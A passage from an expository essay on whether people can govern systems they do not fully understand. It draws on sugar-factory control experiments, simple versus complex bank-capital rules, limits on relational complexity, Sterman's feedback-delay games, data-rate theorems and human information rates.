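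Buchner and colleagues had a simpler explanation. The questions could be about any of the factory's 144 possible combinations of last output and new workforce. Someone who is good at the task stays near the target and sees few of these combinations, while someone who is bad at it swings between extremes and sees many.

The results of the second round in Bonn fitted this account. Students who had met more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56 per cent of the questions right when they had met the combination before, and 39 per cent when they had not. But the direct link between good control and poor answers was too weak to distinguish from chance across all 38 students. It became strong only when Buchner and colleagues set aside ten who had done very badly or very well on both. They chose those ten using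 the same two scores, which makes the stronger link less convincing.

Their next experiment is more relevant to governing, because some of the students had to pursue changing goals. Over three rounds of 20 turns, about half of 81 students kept the same target, while the others got a new one each round. Buchner and colleagues expected the students with changing targets to learn more about the factory, because they would see more of it. They did see more of it, but they answered 8.2 of the 24 questions correctly, against 9.7 for the others. In the last round they also hit the target less often, 6.3 times against 7.8. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw too many combinations to remember. This fits the theorem that an agent needs a richer model to reach many goals than to reach one, since the students had not learned such a model after 60 turns of practice.

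Other researchers found that people could communicate much of what they knew. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (Marescaux, 1997) concluded that knowledge of the sugar factory is accessible to consciousness, and that there is little evidence for a strong split between being able to do the task and being able to describe it. An earlier experiment by Marescaux and two colleagues, which Dienes and Berry describe, helps to explain why others had missed this knowledge. Participants had to say what they would do next in a specific situation, such as having just employed 400 workers and produced 8,000 tons. They answered well when the situation came from their own play and the target was the one they had practised with, but badly when the experimenters had made the situation up.

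Dienes and Berry also report an experiment in which players stopped every ten turns to write instructions for a novice. The instructions helped novices only when players wrote them about forty turns after improving at the task. These players could explain some of what they were doing, but only well after they had acquired the skill. An organisation that lets people act only on reasons they can already state would lose the benefit of that skill in the meantime.

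### When the remembered cases run out

Dienes and Fahey argue that people learn the factory as a kind of look-up table, a store of situations and the responses that worked in them. They trained 20 volunteers for two rounds of 40 turns, and average hits rose from 8.2 to 13. Then they showed each volunteer all twelve levels of output and asked how many workers to employ. The volunteers were right for 26 per cent of the levels they had met in training, but for only 7 per cent of the others. Remembering that they had met a level made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

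A store of remembered cases is useful only while the factory stays the same. Suppose a manager has learned to employ 700 workers after an output of 5,000 tons, which raises output to 9,000. Then a new machine makes output depend only on the number of workers, with every 100 producing 1,000 tons, so the usual 700 now produce 7,000. Someone who understood the old equation and the change could work out a new response for every level at once, but someone who had only the remembered cases would have to relearn them one at a time. That person might also be slow to notice the problem, since in Dienes and Fahey's experiment a sense of having seen a situation before was a poor guide to knowing what to do.

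What people learn by practising on one system may not carry over to another that works in the same way. In experiments that Dienes and Berry review, practice interacting with a simulated person did not help people run an imaginary transport system governed by the same equation. When the rule was easy to see, however, people could deal with situations they had never met. So experience can produce general knowledge, but when a system's workings are hard to see, it may produce only knowledge of particular cases.

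### Policy in small steps

Governments also act on systems they can't fully explain. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Lindblom argued that officials facing a complex problem cannot list every option and trace its consequences, and don't try. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, adopt one, see what happens and adjust. This takes much less understanding than designing a policy from scratch. The results of earlier changes are a fair guide to the next small change, and officials can usually reverse a small mistake. A city that raises its parking charges by a tenth can see within weeks whether shoppers are staying away, and can lower the charges again if they are.

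Small steps keep officials close to situations they have already experienced, where remembered cases are most useful, but they don't guarantee stability. Suppose the manager of the sugar factory uses a crude version of the method, starting with 600 workers and 6,000 tons of output, then adding 100 workers whenever output is below 9,000 tons and removing 100 whenever it is above. Without noise, output rises to 8,000 tons, stays there for a turn and then rises to 10,000. These results all count as hits, but output then falls to 6,000 tons, and from the next turn onwards it swings between 12,000 and 4,000. The manager's corrections made the swings worse even though each step was small and its result came back at once. To do better, the manager must notice the pattern and try a different kind of correction.

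Some policies don't come in small steps. A city can't test a bridge, or one of La Porte's freeways, by building a tenth of it. Harm can also build up over many steps that each look safe, as it did with chlorofluorocarbons.

### Simple rules for complex banks

Haldane and Madouros (2012), both of the Bank of England, made a different case for governing without full understanding. In *The dog and the frisbee*, which Andrew Haldane gave as a speech to central bankers, they argued that regulators should use simple rules to regulate a complex financial system. They compared this to a dog catching a frisbee. A physicist describing the frisbee's flight would have to account for gravity, wind and spin, but the dog catches it by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant.

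Their main reason was that a complex rule contains many numbers that must be estimated from past data, and when data are scarce, the estimates reflect accidents of the past as well as lasting patterns. To show this, Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a known formula and compared forecasters who used formulas of different complexity. A forecaster who had the correct formula but had to estimate its numbers needed more than 400 years of daily prices to beat one who used a much simpler formula. When data are scarce, a simple but inaccurate model of a system can therefore guide decisions better than a correct one whose numbers must be estimated.

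The international rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. The number of calculations a large bank needed to apply them rose from a handful to several million. Most of these calculations weighted each of the bank's assets by its estimated risk before the total was compared with the bank's capital. Haldane and Madouros tested this risk-weighted measure against the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weighting them for risk.

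"The Dog and the Frisbee", a 2012 paper on financial regulation, examined about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. The banks that got into trouble had started with much the same risk-weighted capital ratios as those that survived, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average. Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure.

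Other studies support a limited version of this claim. Yang, an economist at the Université Paris Nanterre, examined 417 bank failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. *Capital ratios as predictors of bank failure*, which used American data from 1988 to 1993, found that simple ratios predicted failure as well as risk-weighted ones a year or two ahead, but less accurately over longer periods. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) recommends using simple methods to complement complex ones.

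All this evidence is about predicting failures, but a regulator has to prevent them. De Gregorio (2012), in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a commentary on the speech, argued that leverage had predicted failure well because regulators had not limited it. Banks had to meet a minimum risk-weighted ratio, so they arranged their business to meet it, which made the ratio a poor guide to the danger they were in. De Gregorio argued that if regulators had limited leverage instead, the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better warning sign.

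The American figures fit this objection, because American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged that possibility, but thought the results might equally mean that complex measures work better for simple banks. To choose between these explanations, they tried to predict the American failures with a formula based on five standard indicators of a bank's health. When they estimated the formula from only 100 banks, it did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Even with 1,000 banks, a single indicator, the share of a bank's assets in cash and similar holdings, did better than all five together. These results support their point about scarce data, but don't answer De Gregorio's objection, because banks did not yet have to meet a target for that indicator.

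Banks adapt to rules. In a second commentary, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Prasad (2012) gave an example from China. In 2007 the central bank, worried about rapid lending, told banks to limit their lending and avoid reporting many new bad loans. Both instructions were simple and sensible. But if the banks had stopped lending to weak state enterprises, their old loans to those enterprises would soon have turned bad, so they kept lending to them and lent little to private companies. Simple rules can also hide complicated decisions. One question raised on the economics website Money and Banking is how a leverage ratio should count credit that a bank has promised but its customers have not yet used. In the debate after the speech, recorded in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012), Haldane admitted that he did not know quite what the simplified rules would look like.

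Haldane and Madouros proposed a shorter rulebook and fewer but much more experienced supervisors, with more room for judgment. Patrick Honohan, another participant in the debate, observed that such judgment amounts to a very complex set of rules, which banks cannot game because supervisors never write them down. The sugar-factory managers gained something similar through practice. But dogs can practise with frisbees every day, whereas large financial crises come, as De Gregorio pointed out, once or twice a century. Haldane and Madouros conceded that most supervisors have worked for less than one full financial cycle of 20 to 30 years. Supervisors therefore have more experience of ordinary years than of the crises they most need to prevent.

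The managers of the sugar factory could get better at running it without being able to explain it because they saw the result of every choice immediately, the equation never changed, mistakes did no harm, and they could try again on the next turn. Under those conditions the second step of the argument is false, since people can learn to control a system, at least roughly, before they understand it. They do much worse when the results arrive late. A bank supervisor may wait years to learn whether a rule works. Meanwhile the banks adapt to it, and a serious mistake can ruin the economy. Doctors can make up for not knowing how a drug works by testing it on many patients, but regulators can't run repeated banking crises to compare their rules. They therefore need to understand enough about why a rule worked to judge whether it will still work after the banks have changed.

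## How much complexity can one person grasp?

To judge whether a banking rule will keep working, a regulator has to consider several things that all affect one another, and there may be too many to keep in mind at once. The third step of the argument is that some systems are too complex or too fast for people to understand. Experiments on complexity partly support this step, because people can relate only about four things to one another at a time. But people have ways around this, and much of the bad management that psychologists have seen in simulated factories and markets happened in tasks well within that limit.

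### Parts and relations

How hard a system is to understand depends more on how its parts interact than on how many there are. A hardware shop may stock 10,000 kinds of screw, but the shopkeeper can look up the price of one without thinking about the rest. Seating ten quarrelsome relatives at a wedding is much harder, because what suits one depends on where the others sit. Ten people make 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, and any of these groups could quarrel.

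In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) estimated that people can hold about seven separate items in memory. An item can be any unit the person finds meaningful, which he called a chunk. Few people can repeat the digits 149217891945 after one hearing, but many can if they hear them as the dates 1492, 1789 and 1945. Nelson Cowan later distinguished the ability to repeat a list, which varies with the task, from the underlying memory store, whose capacity is more constant. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, he put that capacity at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

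Remembering four items is easier than working out how they affect one another. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) therefore measures the difficulty of a thought by the number of variables it relates. In the examples from *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014), "Fido is a dog" involves one variable, "an elephant is larger than a mouse" relates two, an addition such as 2 + 3 = 5 relates three, and a proportion such as 2/3 = 6/9 relates four. Most two-year-olds can handle relations between two things, most five-year-olds can handle three, and young adults reach their limit at four, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015).

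In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and three colleagues tried to find how many variables an adult can process at once. They asked participants to interpret graphs of how several variables combine. The participants were academics used to this kind of data, according to a summary quoted in *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). Suppose a fertiliser raises the wheat crop by more in wet years than in dry ones, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference is greater on clay than on sand, the interaction is three-way, and if it also depends on the variety of wheat, the interaction is four-way. Halford's team chose such problems because people can't easily solve them by taking the variables a few at a time.

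Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that their confidence fell along with their performance, so they seem to have noticed their difficulty.

The experiment used only one kind of problem, so finding out whether the limit is general requires other tasks. Andrews and colleagues gave 83 adults, about half of whom had had a stroke, puzzles in which they moved coloured disks between poles to match a pattern. The number of variables a player had to relate predicted each puzzle's difficulty well. But it overlapped with simpler measures, such as the number of moves, so the relations alone may not have caused the difficulty.

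### Two ways round the limit

People can divide a task into steps that each involve few variables and do them one at a time, which Halford and his colleagues call segmentation. A bookkeeper can add up a thousand figures because each step relates only the running total, the next figure and their sum. Andrews and colleagues therefore rate a task by its hardest step, not by the number of steps. Segmentation suits systems whose parts interact only weakly, which Herbert Simon thought were the most common kind. When the parts interact strongly, it can hide important combined effects. Suppose a new wheat and a fertiliser together double the crop in wet years. A farmer who tries the fertiliser only in dry years, and the wheat only without fertiliser, will never discover this.

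People can also chunk several related variables into a single one. Andrews and colleagues use the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. That is a relation among three variables, but a driver can read it from a dial as one number, which is all she needs to keep to the speed limit. While she thinks of speed as one number, however, she can't inspect the relation inside it. To work out how much sooner she would finish a thirty-mile trip at 60 miles an hour than at 50, she has to go back to distance and time, which give 30 minutes instead of 36.

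She can do that because she learned at school what speed is, while someone who had only ever seen the dial could not. The risk-weighted capital ratio is a similar dial for banks, combining several million calculations into one number. A supervisor can read it at a glance but can't tell from it which risk weights have become wrong.

Chunking also makes the limit of four hard to test. An expert who seems to handle eight variables may be relating four chunks of two. Andrews and colleagues accept that researchers must know how people do a task before they can count its variables. Without that knowledge, a defender of the theory could explain away any success by supposing another chunk. We therefore can't infer much from the limit about how complex a system a well-trained person can come to understand, given time. The limit matters more when someone has to deal with an unfamiliar combination of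 circumstances at once. A worker who reaches it may be unable to go on, but Halford thought it more serious that the worker might simplify the task, leave something out and make the wrong decision.

### Forgetting what is already on its way

People commonly leave something out even when they are not in a hurry. John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, showed this in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989) with a simulated economy in which players could see every variable and take as long as they liked. The 49 players included students, economists, scientists and business executives, several of them company presidents. Each player ran the industry that makes machines for the rest of the economy. Every turn, which stood for two years, the player decided how many machines the industry should order for itself, trying to keep its capacity equal to demand.

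The difficulty is that the industry's own orders add to the demand it has to meet. Outside orders rose once, from 450 to 500 units a turn, and never changed again. A tenth of the industry's machines wore out each turn, so its capacity, K, had to settle at a level that covered both the outside orders and its own replacements:

K = 500 + K/10, which gives K ≈ 556

The industry started with a capacity of 500, so it needed to grow by only about a ninth. The best possible player would have reached the required capacity within five turns. A typical player saw unfilled orders pile up and ordered more machines, which added to the backlog. The player kept ordering until capacity passed 1,600, then ordered nothing for years while the surplus wore out, let capacity fall too far and began a second cycle.

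Sterman scored players by the average gap between capacity and the production that demand required. The best possible score was 19, but players averaged 591, 31 times as much. Without one player's extreme result, the average was still 432, about 23 times the optimum. Only four of the 49 players had steadied the industry by the end.

Sterman then worked out from each player's orders what the player had been responding to. In 27 of the 49 cases, he could detect no allowance for machines that the player had ordered but not yet received. In an earlier working paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), he compares this mistake to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived.

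A small shop shows how the mistake produces swings. Suppose it sells 10 lamps a week, wants 20 in stock, and counts new lamps in its stock three weeks after ordering them. In week 1 it is 5 lamps short. One manager orders the usual 10 plus the shortfall, while another does the same but subtracts any extra lamps already on order.

| Week | Stock, ignoring lamps on order | Order | Stock, counting lamps on order | Order |
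|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The forgetful manager orders the same five lamps three times, cuts back when they all arrive, and has empty shelves by week 11, even though customers have bought ten lamps every week.

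Sterman's working paper reports the same mistake in the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Customers buy four cases of beer a week at first and eight from the fifth week on. Each player orders from the next one up the chain, and the swings grew along the way, so that the brewery's orders reached an average peak of 32 cases. Sterman compared the results with those of a simple rule:

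order = expected sales + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

The target covers the beer that should be in stock and the beer that should be on its way. In the rule, a is the share of any shortfall the player tries to correct at once, and b is the share of the beer on order the player takes into account. The rule did best with both set to 1. Among the 44 players whose records were accurate enough to use, b averaged 0.34, and their teams' costs averaged ten times the rule's costs with those settings. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, found further support for Sterman's account of how people make such decisions.

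After the game, Sterman's players sketched what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew a surge followed by a collapse, and some strongly disbelieved the real figures. Their mistake was partly excusable, because only the retailer saw what customers bought. The investment game is therefore better evidence that people misunderstand such systems, since its players had all the information they needed.

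The limit of four variables doesn't explain this mistake very well. The second shop manager has to keep track of only one more number than the first, and players in the investment game could read the missing variable off the screen. They could have kept track of it but didn't realise that it mattered.

### Side effects and practice

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, gave people much more to keep track of. In one of his simulations, twelve people each had dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa. Most of them improved the food supply and medical care, the population grew, and famine followed. In another, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with a watch factory. Some left it prosperous and others ruined it. Sterman cites Dörner's work as evidence that people think in single chains of cause and effect, which makes them overlook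 side effects. But a simulated town has no agreed best result, so it is hard to say how much better its mayors could have done.

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, isolated the influence of side effects in a much simpler task. Players adjusted a factory's production to keep its stock steady, and in some rounds their production also raised or lowered sales. Diehl told them how strong this link was and how long it took to act. The nine players who finished did fairly well, with costs no more than 50 per cent above the lowest possible in 41 per cent of rounds. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when the effect was strongest. Longer delays made no detectable difference, but nine people are too few to rule out an effect. In the later *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision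 Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), performance got worse with delay.

*Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) tested whether practice cures such problems. Its participants were 122 people at MIT, mostly management students and about a tenth of them mid-career managers. Each launched a new product in five simulated markets, setting its price and the factory's target capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Sales of such a product grow quickly as buyers tell their friends, then fall once almost everyone who wants one has it. New capacity takes about a year to arrive, so a firm that expands while sales are growing may receive the extra capacity after they have fallen.

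One player's profits were slightly above average. Orders for that player's product peaked at about 2.7 million units in the twelfth quarter, but capacity kept growing until the eighteenth, when it reached 3.7 million just as orders hit their lowest point. In the quarter when losses reached $475 million, the player wrote "fire the CEO" in the log.

Paich and Sterman compared the players with a rule that used only costs, industry sales, unfilled orders and current capacity. The rule set prices at a fixed margin over costs and assumed that sales would keep growing at their current rate, so it could not predict the bust. Players' profits nevertheless averaged less than 24 per cent of the rule's, and the rule beat them in 492 of 565 games.

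Players did improve, from 13 per cent of the rule's profits in their first game to 63 per cent in their fifth, though they had stopped improving by then. But they improved no faster in the markets with strong word of mouth and few repeat purchases, where they had done worst. This may be because, according to Paich and Sterman's analysis of their decisions, players relied more with each game on the demand they remembered and less on current orders. They were learning roughly how big these markets were, which would be little use for a product that sold in different numbers. The managers of the simulated sugar factory had similarly learned particular cases rather than how the factory worked.

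### Thinking one understands

People who know that a system is too complicated for them can be cautious or ask for help. Halford's academics lost confidence as their problems got harder, but people often don't notice that they don't understand familiar things. In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of them worked. After trying, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities.

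People who can use a thing easily tend to think they know how it works, which makes chunking riskier than it looks. A driver who knows that she doesn't understand the speedometer, one of the devices in the experiment, can ask someone who does, but she won't ask if she thinks she already understands it. The experiment also suggests a simple test. Before changing a system, officials could write out each step by which they expect the change to work, and see where they get stuck. This would reveal gaps in their explanation, but not necessarily errors in an explanation they could write out fluently.

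### Would real managers do better?

Better displays have had mixed results. When players of the beer game can see one another's stocks, those furthest from the customer benefit most, but players still make biased decisions. Fuller instructions together with a suggested ordering rule have improved results in the investment game. Merely presenting the same information differently may help less. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' explanations of their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex, but they couldn't handle that complexity effectively with either of two formats.

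Critics can also object that students playing a game for an hour are not experienced managers. Sterman's investment game partly meets this objection, because its players included executives and company presidents, and even the best score was more than four times the optimum (lower scores were better). But the players tried an unfamiliar game only once, and a company president who has spent twenty years in one industry has had much longer to learn its delays. Sterman notes that most people learn from experience to allow for alcohol they have drunk but not yet felt. But alcohol takes effect within the hour, whereas a factory manager may change jobs before the results of an investment come in.

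Sterman also makes a concession that limits what his experiments show about real firms. He doesn't find it credible that individual managers forget what they have on order, because their purchasing departments keep lists. He thinks the trouble in markets such as farming, property and machine tools is that pending orders are spread across many competing firms, none of which can see the total. Ten developers may each know how many offices they are building and still, between them, build twice as many as the city needs. A register of building permits would do more to prevent this than making each developer cleverer.

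When the relevant figures are available, a rule with a few terms can control these simulated systems much better than human judgment does. A manager can follow such a rule without understanding the whole system, but someone has to know where it applies. Sterman took the ordering rule that best described the players in his investment game, with their average settings, and applied it to a single firm too small for its orders to affect total demand. The firm adjusted quickly to the rise in demand, without swings. In the full industry, the same rule with the same settings produced a boom and bust as large as the players' own. A manager who had used the rule successfully in a small firm for years would have had good reason to trust it, and no experience to show why it would fail across the whole industry.

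## When does a system move too fast for people to control?

Sterman's players could take as long as they liked over each decision because the simulated economy stood still until they made it. Real systems keep changing while people think, so a controller may fail because its first correction comes too late or because it cannot take in information fast enough. A person can be well within one of these limits and far beyond the other.

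### How far an error grows before anyone can act

The feedback delay is the time between a change in a system and the first effect of the controller's response. It matters most where a deviation makes itself worse, as when a stick balanced on someone's palm begins to tip. If the deviation doubles every T seconds and the delay is d seconds, then by the time the first correction takes effect it has grown by a factor of

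2^(d/T)

How long a person takes to respond depends on how much they have to work out. Moulton, Rudie and colleagues (2023), in *Capacity Limits Lead to Information Bottlenecks in Ongoing Rapid Motor Behaviors*, give response times from 100 milliseconds, for a movement planned in advance, to 700 milliseconds, for recognising the emotion in a face. Diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar machine takes much longer.

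| Deviation doubles every | Growth in ¼ second | Growth in 1 second | Growth in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| minute | 1.003 times | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 seconds | 1.02 times | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| second | 1.2 times | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| tenth of a second | 5.7 times | 1,024 times | about 10^30 times |

No real process grows by a factor of 10^30, so this one will have broken something or run out of something long before the correction arrives.

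The same arithmetic explains why many people can balance a broom handle on a palm but hardly anyone can balance a pencil. The tilt of a metre-long stick doubles about every 0.18 seconds, so it grows by a factor of 2.6 in a quarter of a second. The tilt of a 15-centimetre pencil doubles every 0.07 seconds, so it grows about twelvefold in the same time.

Knowing the system helps, because someone who knows how fast a tilt grows can aim the correction at where the stick will be when the hand gets there. But small mistakes in judging the tilt still grow by the same factor before anyone can respond, and so do disturbances that arrive just after the person has looked. The correction also has to be that much stronger, and a hand or a brake can apply only so much force.

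### How many bits a controller needs

A controller that responds instantly can still fail if it learns too little. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum for linear systems that change in steps. At each step, the system multiplies a deviation by a growth factor, g, and the controller adds a correction:

new deviation = g × old deviation + correction + disturbance

A system may have several such deviations, each with its own factor. To keep them all within bounds, the controller must receive more than

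log₂ g₁ + log₂ g₂ + … bits per step,

where the sum includes only factors greater than 1.

Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which one bit per step is enough. At each step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3/2 and a disturbance shifts it by up to half a unit in either direction. The controller receives only whether the deviation was above zero at the start of the step, and pushes it 1.5 units the other way. If the deviation starts at 2, it grows to 3, the worst disturbance takes it to 3.5, and the push returns it to 2. If it starts barely above zero, the worst disturbance takes it to about −0.5 and the push takes it to about −2. A deviation that starts between −2 and 2 therefore stays in that range, although the controller never receives its size. The theorem's minimum here is log₂ 1.5, or just under 0.6 bits per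 step.

A controller needs a minimum amount of information at each step because growth widens the range of possible deviations. If it knows only that a deviation lies somewhere in a ten-unit range, and deviations double at each step, then one step later the deviation could be anywhere in a twenty-unit range. One bit rules out half of that range, which only restores the original ten units. Disturbances also widen the range, so the controller needs more than one bit. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, explain the limit much as Ashby did, by counting the different corrections a controller can choose from, which is at most 2^n with n bits.

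To control a deviation that doubles every T seconds, a controller needs more than 1/T bits of information a second. A deviation that doubles every second therefore requires more than one bit a second. One that doubles every tenth of a second requires more than ten, because it grows 1,024-fold in a second and log₂ 1,024 is 10. Ten separate deviations that each double every second also require more than ten bits a second in total, as do fifty that each double every five seconds. Speed and complexity both increase the information required, so either can overwhelm a controller that receives too little.

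However, only unstable complexity adds to the control a system needs. A warehouse may hold a million boxes, but boxes that stay where someone put them add nothing. Deviations that fade by themselves add nothing either, so designers can make a system easier to control by having it correct itself. A ship with a heavy keel rights itself, for example, so nobody has to attend to keeping it upright.

Sahai and Mitter also show that when messages are unreliable, the usual measure of a communication line's capacity overstates what a controller can use, because it allows unlimited time to correct errors. On a bad telephone line, someone can get a number across by repeating it, but this is useless if the number has changed in the meantime. A controller needs a line on which the chance of a mistake about any message falls quickly as further messages arrive.

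Controlling a system takes even more information when the system is not well known. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2018) studies controllers that have only a rough estimate of a growth factor. If the factor is known to be exactly 2, the controller needs more than one bit per step. If the factor is known only to lie between 1.65 and 2.35, the minimum is 1.28 bits, which is more than the 1.23 bits needed when the factor is known to be 2.35, the worst value in the range. If the estimate could be wrong by 1 or more in either direction, no amount of information is enough in the paper's set-up, where the controller doesn't learn the factor as it goes along. Understanding and information can therefore partly replace each other, so someone who understands a fast system badly has to watch it more closely.

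### How many bits a person can supply

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when typing random letters.

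Other activities give similar figures. Memory champions take in about 5 bits a second when memorising strings of ones and zeros, and 18 for the order of a pack of cards. The best Tetris players manage about 7. The rate is 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, although the speech figure does not account for some of the redundancy in language. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates only 3 to 4 bits a second for cognitive control, the process of selecting what to attend to. Ten is a round number for a range from about 3 to 50. Even at 50 bits a second, the fastest-growing single deviation a person could control would double every fiftieth of a second, which is slow for a computer.

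At ten bits a second, the theorem's limit is one deviation that doubles every tenth of a second, or ten that double every second. In practice a person would probably fail well before either limit, for different reasons. The fast deviation grows almost sixfold within a quarter-second delay. The ten slower ones grow by only a fifth in that time, but Zheng and Meister argue that people can follow only one train of thought at once. Someone who attends to each deviation in turn for one second leaves it alone for the next nine, and in that time it grows to 512 times its size.

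Moulton and colleagues studied what people do when they can't keep up. Participants used two paddles on a screen to hit objects that arrived faster and faster, until everyone fell behind. They then kept hitting objects at a fairly steady rate and missed the rest, especially those near the edges. Some also played a version in which they had to hit two shapes and avoid six others, which reduced performance, most of all among the most skilled players. Letting some objects go was sensible in this game because a missed object did no further harm, but in an unstable system the deviations that people neglect keep growing.

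Critics of the ten-bit figure object that it leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). He and a colleague, Pruszynski, also published this objection as a comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes them as holding that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. The objection matters less for someone reading alarms on a control panel and deciding what to do about them than for someone riding a bicycle.

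Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, measured the rate in a task closer to the one in the theorem. Eleven people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a bar that moved from side to side across a screen. Lam and Zénon varied the amount of noise in the bar's movement across four conditions to make it more or less predictable. They could separate participants' predictions from the corrections participants made after seeing the bar move, because a correction can reflect only what the person saw some time earlier. That delay was between about 230 and 270 milliseconds for ten participants and around 380 for the other.

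The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits a second. The rate was lowest when the bar was easiest to predict and highest when it was hardest, and prediction contributed less as the rate rose. People therefore don't process information at one fixed rate, and they need less of it when they can predict what is coming. The top of the range is close to Zheng and Meister's figure, even though this task involved continuous movement. This is limited evidence against much higher rates. The study was small, used a single direction of movement, and probably underestimated the true rate, as Lam and Zénon acknowledge. The bar also moved in the same way whatever the participants did, so their errors did not grow by themselves the way a falling stick's tilt does.

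### Why there is no single speed limit

Few real systems are linear. Kawan and Yüksel note that treating a nonlinear system as linear works well for keeping it close to a chosen point, but "almost not at all" for bringing it under control from any starting point. For example, a pendulum held upside down needs constant correction, but once it has fallen it hangs safely without any.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved a limit that also covers nonlinear and noisy systems. When a controller that has been holding a system steady suddenly stops, uncertainty about the system's state begins to grow. The initial rate of that growth is the minimum rate at which the controller must have been using information. This limit applies even to systems in which deviations do not keep growing on their own. Unlike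 the limit in the data-rate theorem, it also depends on how precisely the controller has to hold the system.

Their simplest example is a switch that flips at random between two positions. If it flips once a second on average, and the controller wants it in the right position for a fraction p of the time, the minimum is

(2p − 1) × log₂(p / (1 − p)) bits a second

| Time in the right position | Minimum bits a second |
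|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 |

By this measure, ten bits a second is barely enough to keep one switch right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it could keep three right 90 per cent of the time, or twenty right 70 per cent of the time. So whether a system is too fast to control depends partly on how much error people can accept. Very little information may be enough for rough steering. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria navigate using about a hundredth of a bit a second.

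The human figures are also a poor guide to what a person can control with help. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the ten-bit figure counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few such choices a second, while practised fingers, touch and the cube's mechanism take care of the rest. Tools can take care of much more. The theorems apply to the whole controller, so an autopilot can supply nearly all the information needed to keep an aircraft level while the pilot chooses only the heading. The pilot's ten bits a second then limit how often the heading can change, but not how unstable the aircraft can be.

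People also arrange their surroundings to suit their own speed. Zheng and Meister observe that engineers have designed roads and bridges for drivers who process ten bits a second. Competition has made financial markets less suited to human speed, because a firm can profit by trading slightly faster than its rivals.

### Price jumps that nobody can interrupt

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes too quick for people to interrupt. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in one direction without turning back, and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within a second and a half. They found 18,520 such events, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. Some lasted longer than a second, but very short ones were much more common, with about ten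 times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

One market crash was over in 25 milliseconds. By one estimate, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities nobody can notice a problem and react to it in less than about a second. No trader could have intervened in that crash, however well they understood markets.

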